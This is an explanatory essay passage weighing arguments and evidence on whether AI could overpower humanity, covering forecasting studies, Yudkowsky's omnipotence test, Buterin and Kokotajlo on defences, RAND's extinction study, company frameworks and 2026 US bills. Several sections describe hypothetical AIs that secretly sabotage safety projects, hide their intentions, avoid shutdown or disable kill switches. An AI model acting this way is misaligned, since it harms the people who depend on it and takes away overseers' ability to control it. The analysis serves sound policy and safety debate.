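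Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the mistake must be in the numbers or the choice of stages. Yudkowsky had criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people preserved by cryonics, which freezes them after death, could be revived. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he did think one path was far more likely than the others. He also asked for more examples of the method doing well or badly before anyone called it a fallacy.

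Another commenter explained why conditioning each step on the earlier ones is harder than it sounds. If the first several steps towards reviving a frozen person all went well, that would be a surprise, and something must have caused it. Perhaps cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would make the later steps more likely too. Few people can make all these adjustments across thirty steps.

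The same problem affects Carlsmith's fifth premise. If AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage, they are probably more capable than we expected, or people are worse at controlling them, and either would make humanity more likely to lose power. But that much damage might also frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith correctly asks for a probability conditional on the earlier premises, but it is hard to know whether anyone's intuition supplies it. Small errors also compound. If all six of his figures were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100 percent, their product would be nearly 13 percent, and if all were ten points lower, it would be about 1.6 percent.

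People who count routes can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes leads to a large overestimate of the total. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 1 percent chance. The true total is about 18 percent. If someone who is uncomfortable with very small numbers gives each route 5 percent, the total becomes 64 percent. This mistake is harder to catch because people who call the case for AI risk disjunctive rarely write down numbers.

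### How stories and lists affect judgement

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even professionals can judge a more detailed forecast to be more likely. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of whom were professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would completely suspend relations that year. The second forecast can't be more likely than the first, because it comes true only if the first does. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 percent for the second forecast and 0.14 percent for the first.

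*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) also describes a similar test with students. On average, they put the probability of a flood drowning more than a thousand people somewhere in North America at 2.2 percent, and the probability of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. In both tests, the added detail supplied a cause, which made the outcome easier to imagine. An attack story does the same for an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky warned of this effect in 2008, but readers who know of the warning may still be influenced by it.

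Listing several possibilities can also raise people's estimates, although in this case the higher estimate need not be illogical. Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) explains this by proposing that people judge a description of an event rather than the event itself. In their study of students' estimates of the causes of death in the United States, those who considered natural causes as a whole attributed 58 percent of deaths to them. Others attributed 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 percent. A list of ways an AI could win should therefore raise people's estimates even if it tells them nothing new.

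The higher estimate could still be right. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, which ended with a branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 percent of failures to that last branch. The researchers removed several major branches for another group, which should have raised the last branch's share to about 47 percent, but this group gave it only 14 percent. People neglected causes they hadn't been shown. This supports defenders who say that we underestimate routes to catastrophe nobody has thought of, provided that such routes exist, as the missing causes did for the car.

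A defender and a critic can therefore get very different reactions to the same attack story. It sounds more likely than it should when the defender tells it as a connected series of events, and may sound less likely than it should when the critic splits it into ten conditions and asks for the probability of each. Readers can check their own estimates by trying both approaches and looking for where their answers diverge.

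### Essays about AI risk

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes a 2016 test of persuasion about AI, in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked roughly three thousand people to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Readers then rated their concern about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10.

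Concern rose by about half a point on average, and about two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. All four AI essays did better than the control, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. Readers' average rating of the claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans rose from 6.8 out of 10 to 7.1 after reading. They were less sure that a superintelligence would become hostile (6.4, rising to 6.8), and much less sure that a human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year (4.8, rising to 5.2).

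The capability premise was therefore not the main difficulty for these readers. But they read a blog that often discussed AI risk, and 60 percent already knew the debate fairly well. Some may also have raised their scores out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander compared complete essays that differed in length, tone and argument, so his results can't show whether an attack story helps. A better test would give people the same essay with a nanofactory story, a story about ordinary robots, or no story, and would include chemists and engineers.

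Research on other subjects suggests that how well a story persuades people may depend on how frightened they are. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020), which combined the results of 61 studies, found that statistics generally persuaded people more than anecdotes did, but that anecdotes worked better when people were emotionally involved, for instance because of a severe threat or a danger to their health. AI catastrophe is a severe threat if it is real. But anecdotes usually describe real events, whereas an attack story describes something that has never happened, so a sceptical reader may treat it differently.

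### What sceptical forecasters doubted

The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned sceptics in much more detail. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity for experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

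The institute then looked for the reasons in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's went from 25 to 20 percent.

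Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas, but the sceptics doubted much of what was supposed to happen next. Many said that extinction required a long series of unlikely steps. They doubted that nuclear weapons or engineered diseases could kill everyone, and that AI would develop advanced nanotechnology in time. They also thought that even an AI with a suitable weapon would face enormous logistical problems. One sceptic pointed out that about three-quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at subsistence level, so more than seven million people would be left even if everybody else died.

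The worried participants replied that an advanced AI would have years to change the world before it attacked, and could arrange for fewer people to live out of its reach. They also thought it would find methods that people couldn't imagine. Each group could summarise the other's arguments. A worried participant said that "extinction looks conjunctive" to sceptics, meaning that it requires many separate things to happen, while "non-extinction looks conjunctive" to her own side.

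Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1 percent and the worried group's to 32 percent. The worried estimate was therefore 32 times the sceptical one, compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. The difficulty of killing everyone explains part of the disagreement, but a large part remains, because the groups still differed widely about a disaster that would not require it.

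Another part of the explanation may be that people who allow for unforeseen outcomes make different assumptions about what those outcomes are. In a conversation between two participants, whom the researchers call Blake and Wesley, Blake gave existential catastrophe about a one-in-a-thousand chance, although he was not confident that people would invent adequate safeguards in time. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a million outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley asked why people would survive in nearly all of them: "Why does the complexity save you?" A longer list of attack stories wouldn't settle their disagreement, because Blake could accept every story as possible and still believe that something else would probably happen.

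The sceptics said that demonstrations would move them more than theories. If evaluators found by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. This was among the best questions for bringing the groups together, but on average the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between their estimates. Another informative question for the sceptics was whether leading forecasters would come to expect a technology capable of causing extinction. Of the five most informative questions for the worried group, most were about alignment and none was about lethal technology, so evidence that reassured the sceptics about weapons would do little to reassure the worried group.

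The groups' estimates were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of at least one very bad result from AI, and the worried group gave 40 percent. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045. So many of the sceptics' doubts about mechanism were about how much could happen by 2100.

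Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the tournament's forecasts with events on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. It found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

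This should make sceptics less confident that they have until 2450. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI could overpower people, because the questions on AI were mostly about test scores and similar measures of progress. A forecaster could be wrong by ten years about when an AI would win a mathematics medal and still be right that it is very hard to reach every village in Papua New Guinea.

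## What each view asks of defences, company rules and law

Companies and governments have to make rules before forecasters agree on whether an AI could overpower people. Someone who accepts the general capability claim will want rules that work whatever method an AI uses, while someone who asks for a mechanism will want to know which attack each rule would stop. Security engineers have faced a similar choice for decades and use both approaches.

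### Assuming an attacker's powers

Designers of secure communications usually begin by assuming what an attacker can do, before anyone describes a specific attack. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao imagined an attacker who controls the whole network and can read, block, change or invent any message, but can't decrypt one without the right key. Designers then try to prove that no combination of these actions would reveal a secret. A successful proof covers every attack that uses only those powers, including attacks nobody has thought of.

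A security proof applies only to the system as the proof describes it. Researchers had proved part of WPA2, the system that protected most Wi-Fi networks, secure years before Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a serious flaw in it in 2017. The proof was correct, but it left out the moment when a device starts using a new key, which is where the flaw was. Specific attacks still matter to engineers because they reveal what a general description has missed.

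Engineers also have to decide how powerful an attacker to assume. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that a cipher can withstand even an attacker with unlimited computing power, but only if the secret key is at least as long as the message. Hardly anyone can deliver keys that long, so engineers design most ciphers to resist attackers with limited computing power. A common key length allows 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, but that margin would disappear if somebody found a fast enough way to break the cipher without trying every key.

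### An AI that could do anything

Nobody can list a superintelligence's powers as precisely as Dolev and Yao listed their attacker's, and Yudkowsky proposed not trying. In his 2008 chapter, he calls absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption" for building a friendly AI. He argues that if an AI would hurt people when given magic, its design is wrong even if it never gets any. Assuming absolute power doesn't mean predicting it, just as engineers who build a lift to hold several times its permitted load don't expect anyone to overload it that much. The failure of the emailed-protein story would therefore be no reason to drop the rule.

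In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky turned the rule into a question for designers. If the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose, would it still avoid catastrophe, or at least fail safely? He compares an AI that fails this test to rocket software that would crash if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the software, he says, even if the planets weren't going to line up for a hundred years.

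Some reasonable-sounding plans fail this test. For example, programmers who plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button are assuming that it can't improve faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI pause itself whenever it gains an ability that people haven't approved. He would also have it choose only from approved kinds of plan, since a list of forbidden plans can't include the ones nobody has imagined. He allows guesses about an AI's limits only as a backup. In his view, designers should first make an AI that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world, and can then also put its computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

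It is not clear that any useful AI could pass the test. Few people would trust their closest friend with unlimited power, and an all-powerful AI could do terrible harm by taking a badly worded request literally. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the AI only has to notice that something very strange has happened and switch itself off. This is much easier than using unlimited power well, but the AI would still have to recognise the situation and be willing to stop. Developers can't check this by reading the code, because they train their AIs rather than program them by hand. They can't run the test either, because they can't make an AI omnipotent. They can only try to convince it that it has some new power, and a clever AI might not believe them.

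A company that treated the test as a strict condition might therefore never release an advanced AI. Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, would accept that. People who expect AIs to remain fairly weak would think the company was giving up a great deal for very little safety.

The rule also has a less demanding use, however. Yudkowsky counts it as a bug if an AI searches for a way to harm people or get past a safeguard, even if the search is sure to fail. A company that relied on its AI being too weak to succeed would find a failed attempt reassuring, but Yudkowsky's rule would require it to find out why the AI had tried. It could do this without settling any argument about nanotechnology.

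### Armour for the sheep

The assumption of absolute power is useless for deciding which defences to build, because no air filter or software patch would stop an omnipotent attacker. A specific story is more helpful. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) examines what could prevent each part of the attack with biological weapons and drones at the end of that scenario. His main complaint is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, which is odd given that medicine in the scenario has cured cancer by 2029.

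Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, that people who learned at once that they were infected could cut it another threefold, and that even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, that is a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would bring this down to about 0.8, and an outbreak dies away when the number is below one. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the measures' combined effect, and a factor of 10 would leave each person infecting 1.5 others, so measles would keep spreading. An AI could also look for a disease that these measures handled badly. Buterin argues that a good chance of the attack partly failing might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose, but he doesn't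 claim that people would come through such an attack unharmed.

He is more hopeful about computer security than most experts. He thinks attackers with a superhuman bug-finder will do well at first, but once developers have one too, they can remove the bugs before releasing their software. He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person, couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep us alive, then superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario assumes. In 2008 Yudkowsky was pessimistic about defence in general, pointing out that people invented guns centuries before bulletproof vests and still have no shield against a nuclear explosion. Both may be right, because a programmer can in principle remove every serious flaw from a small program, but nobody can do that to a human body.

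Buterin says his defences would save most people only if the AI does not control every police force and local defence system, cannot hack all of them at once, and does not control what people read so thoroughly that they see no need for protection. He therefore favours spreading defensive technology widely, which he calls "armor the sheep", over giving one power the means to "hunt down all the wolves". He also wants to slow the development of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced chips. He thinks racing to build a single dominant AI, in the hope that it turns out friendly, could remove the rivals who might stop it.

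Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with much of this, including the danger of a single dominant AI. He accepted that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his story. But he objected that all the best AIs in his scenario are secretly hostile, so companies and officials who wanted protective devices would be asking those same AIs to build them. The AIs could fund plenty of impressive safety projects and quietly neglect the few that mattered. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on this problem.

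In the same discussion, Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover, suggested that the company could catch such sabotage by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defences and separately asking human experts for theirs. It would be suspicious if the experts had a superb idea that the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that the employees would agree on what the omission meant. He compared them to members of the public who see that OpenAI isn't doing everything it could to limit its own power, but can't tell whether that is sinister or just ordinary corporate behaviour. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build defences in time, and asked why, before chatbots started causing delusions, nobody had made an AI to talk people out of them.

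The disagreement between Buterin and Kokotajlo hardly depends on the biology. Buterin's defences work if somebody has a trustworthy AI not far behind the best one, and mostly fail otherwise. Both men could support building air filters and better disease detection now, while people can still check the work themselves. The story gave Buterin definite steps to attack and led Kokotajlo to say exactly what his forecast depended on, which the general claim could not have done.

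### What RAND could not rule out

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined attack stories involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival, and tried to disprove it. They counted an attack as successful only if it killed every human, and asked whether an AI could do this rather than whether it would want to.

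They found no plausible way for an AI to do this with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and spread out for even the world's more than 12,000 warheads to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone, after which the AI would have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report concluded about this route that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

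The climate route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't kill everyone, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team concluded that enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable, and called this a true extinction threat. They were less sure what an AI would add, since it would have to organise manufacturing on a huge scale and hide both the gases and their effects. They added that an attacker might combine methods, so that each would need to do less damage.

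Vermeer's team then listed four things an AI would need for any of these plans: the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. This list is more useful than the verdicts on the individual routes because it applies to all of them. Someone who expects the AI to use an entirely different weapon can still watch for most of these four things.

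The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to these three fields. The Observatory, which works on threats to human survival, also thinks the team used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone, as conquerors usually do. The Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, so about one death per 8,000 people was enough. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

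The ratio is misleading because the Dutch surrendered to an invading army, not just to one air raid, and an AI would need comparable force behind its threats. But the Observatory is right that takeover is a lower bar than extinction, since survivors in remote places would not prevent it.

The two sides also favour different policies. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better detection of pandemics, and research on AI safety. All of these would be worthwhile even if no AI ever attacked anyone. He rejects halting AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Observatory thinks a wait-and-see approach would be irresponsible. The study of the three routes cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on how likely other routes are and how much people are willing to give up to avoid them.

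### Remedies that conflict

A defence against one story can make another more likely. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes this the central point of *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes sense if the main danger is a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon. But if the main danger is a small group that uses AI to seize power, the restriction gives that group what it needs, and it would be safer for courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too.

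Barak's answer depends on the threat. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, so he would concentrate on getting good tools to hospitals and town halls that can't afford security staff. He is less sure that defenders will have the advantage with biological weapons. He wants companies to keep their models from helping with these weapons, but only to gain time, because free models will eventually be good enough to help anyone. In the meantime, he thinks governments should screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks early and prepare to produce vaccines quickly.

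He illustrates the danger of a broad response with his own story. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and, to prevent more misuse, keeps all new models from the public, so only the AI laboratories and the security services have them. Rumours spread about what these secret AIs can do. China starts a secret project, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first, starting a war.

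Barak concludes that restrictions should address "specific measurable risks" and not hypothetical ones. This standard would guard against rules that do more harm than the danger they address, but it is hard to apply to an unforeseen attack, whose risk nobody can measure in advance. Barak himself says a much more intelligent player in a contest might predict its opponent's strategy and have moves the opponent doesn't know about. He also thinks the bad outcome he considers most likely, a "hot mess" of many smaller failures, is by nature hard to predict. A government that acted only on measured risks would have trouble preparing for that too.

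### Scenarios, thresholds and safety cases

Existing rules mix the two approaches. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, for the most advanced models, names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI. Companies must also look for other serious risks. For each risk they identify, they must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, which guide their tests and estimates.

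The Code requires attack stories, but it doesn't make belief in the risk depend on them. A company can't drop loss of control from its list on the grounds that its staff found every takeover story unconvincing. The stories are meant to help staff work out what to test.

Company frameworks give attack stories more influence. In its Frontier Safety Framework (2024), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could do severe damage, then determines the minimum capabilities the model would need to do it. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger safeguards.

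The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets five conditions for tracking a risk. There must be a plausible path from the AI's abilities to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure those abilities. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must go beyond what people could do with older tools, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to repair. This version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets aside several less certain risks for further research.

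An attack method that nobody has imagined can't meet OpenAI's first two conditions. Yudkowsky would say that these conditions therefore leave out the greatest danger. OpenAI could reply that a company needs a measurable threshold to know when to stop, and that "the AI might think of something" applies equally to every model. Tracking self-improvement is a partial solution, since an AI that could greatly improve itself would become more dangerous by almost every route, including unknown ones. A company can measure this ability without knowing which weapon the improved AI would choose.

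A safety case shifts the burden of explanation from critics to the developer. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument that an AI developer could make. The simplest, inability, is that the AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.

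This puts the developer in the same position as critics of the risk case, who can't refute the general claim one story at a time. The developer's best argument is that the AI lacks something every route needs, such as one of the items on RAND's list. Tests might show, for instance, that it can't carry out a long plan without human help. As AIs improve, such arguments will stop working. The developer would then need a different argument, such as that the AI is trustworthy and wouldn't cause a catastrophe even if it could. That is close to arguing that the AI would pass the omnipotence test.

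### Who has to convince whom

In late 2026, American legislators were still deciding who should have to prove what. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. In October, Politico published a fourth proposal, a draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

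| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Refuse the approval that an advanced model needs before release | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | Block a dangerous model, but with no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan |
| SAFE AI Act | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous or breaks government standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
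| Anthropic's draft | Persuade a federal court | Anthropic has promised changes |

The greatest contrast is between the MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that to block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a judge, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, noticed that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk.

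The chess argument would be almost worthless in that courtroom because it gives reasons to expect a superintelligence to win but no method or date, and a judge would want both. If the judge applied the usual civil standard, the government would also have to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. A model with a 10 percent chance of causing one would pass easily, although aviation regulators would ground an aircraft for a far smaller risk. The government might also be reluctant to describe the most worrying attacks because, as Nielsen argues, a convincing recipe for disaster is itself dangerous. Judges can hear secret evidence, but that takes time, and the developer's lawyers would still need a chance to answer it.

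Under the MONITOR Act, a model whose dangers nobody understood could stay unreleased until its developer had satisfied the regulator. That suits people who accept the general capability claim, but a regulator that tested only for known weapons could approve a model that was dangerous in some new way. Officials could also misuse their power of approval, for example by holding back the models of companies they disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after its treatment by the Trump administration. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge involved, and people who share Barak's fear of concentrated power might want one too.

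Anthropic's draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be revised. He or she also suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security, AIs that escape containment, and automated AI research.

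Some proposals don't require choosing between attack stories. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AIs to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would help against many kinds of attack, but it assumes that the AI can't disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere, which is the kind of assumption Yudkowsky warns against. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies. Monitors could see the details of a dangerous finding without anyone having to publish them.

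The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in this direction. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to others, which would encourage care about every kind of accident but couldn't compensate anyone after an extinction. The government could also limit how fast a company's AIs improve and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit makes sense if a large gap in ability is dangerous whatever the AI would do with it, but it is much harder to justify to someone who first wants to see how an attack would work.

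Even a strict national law might not be enough for Yudkowsky. In 2008 he wrote that legislation could work if most developers obeyed it and no single violator could cause a global disaster. If a single violator could, a law that bound only American companies would leave everyone exposed to developers elsewhere. That fits his demand for international controls on chips.

As of 4 December 2026, none of these proposals was law. A new Congress takes over in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse unless someone reintroduces it. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn found, AI's efficiency at choosing research experiments would grow 64-fold in that time.
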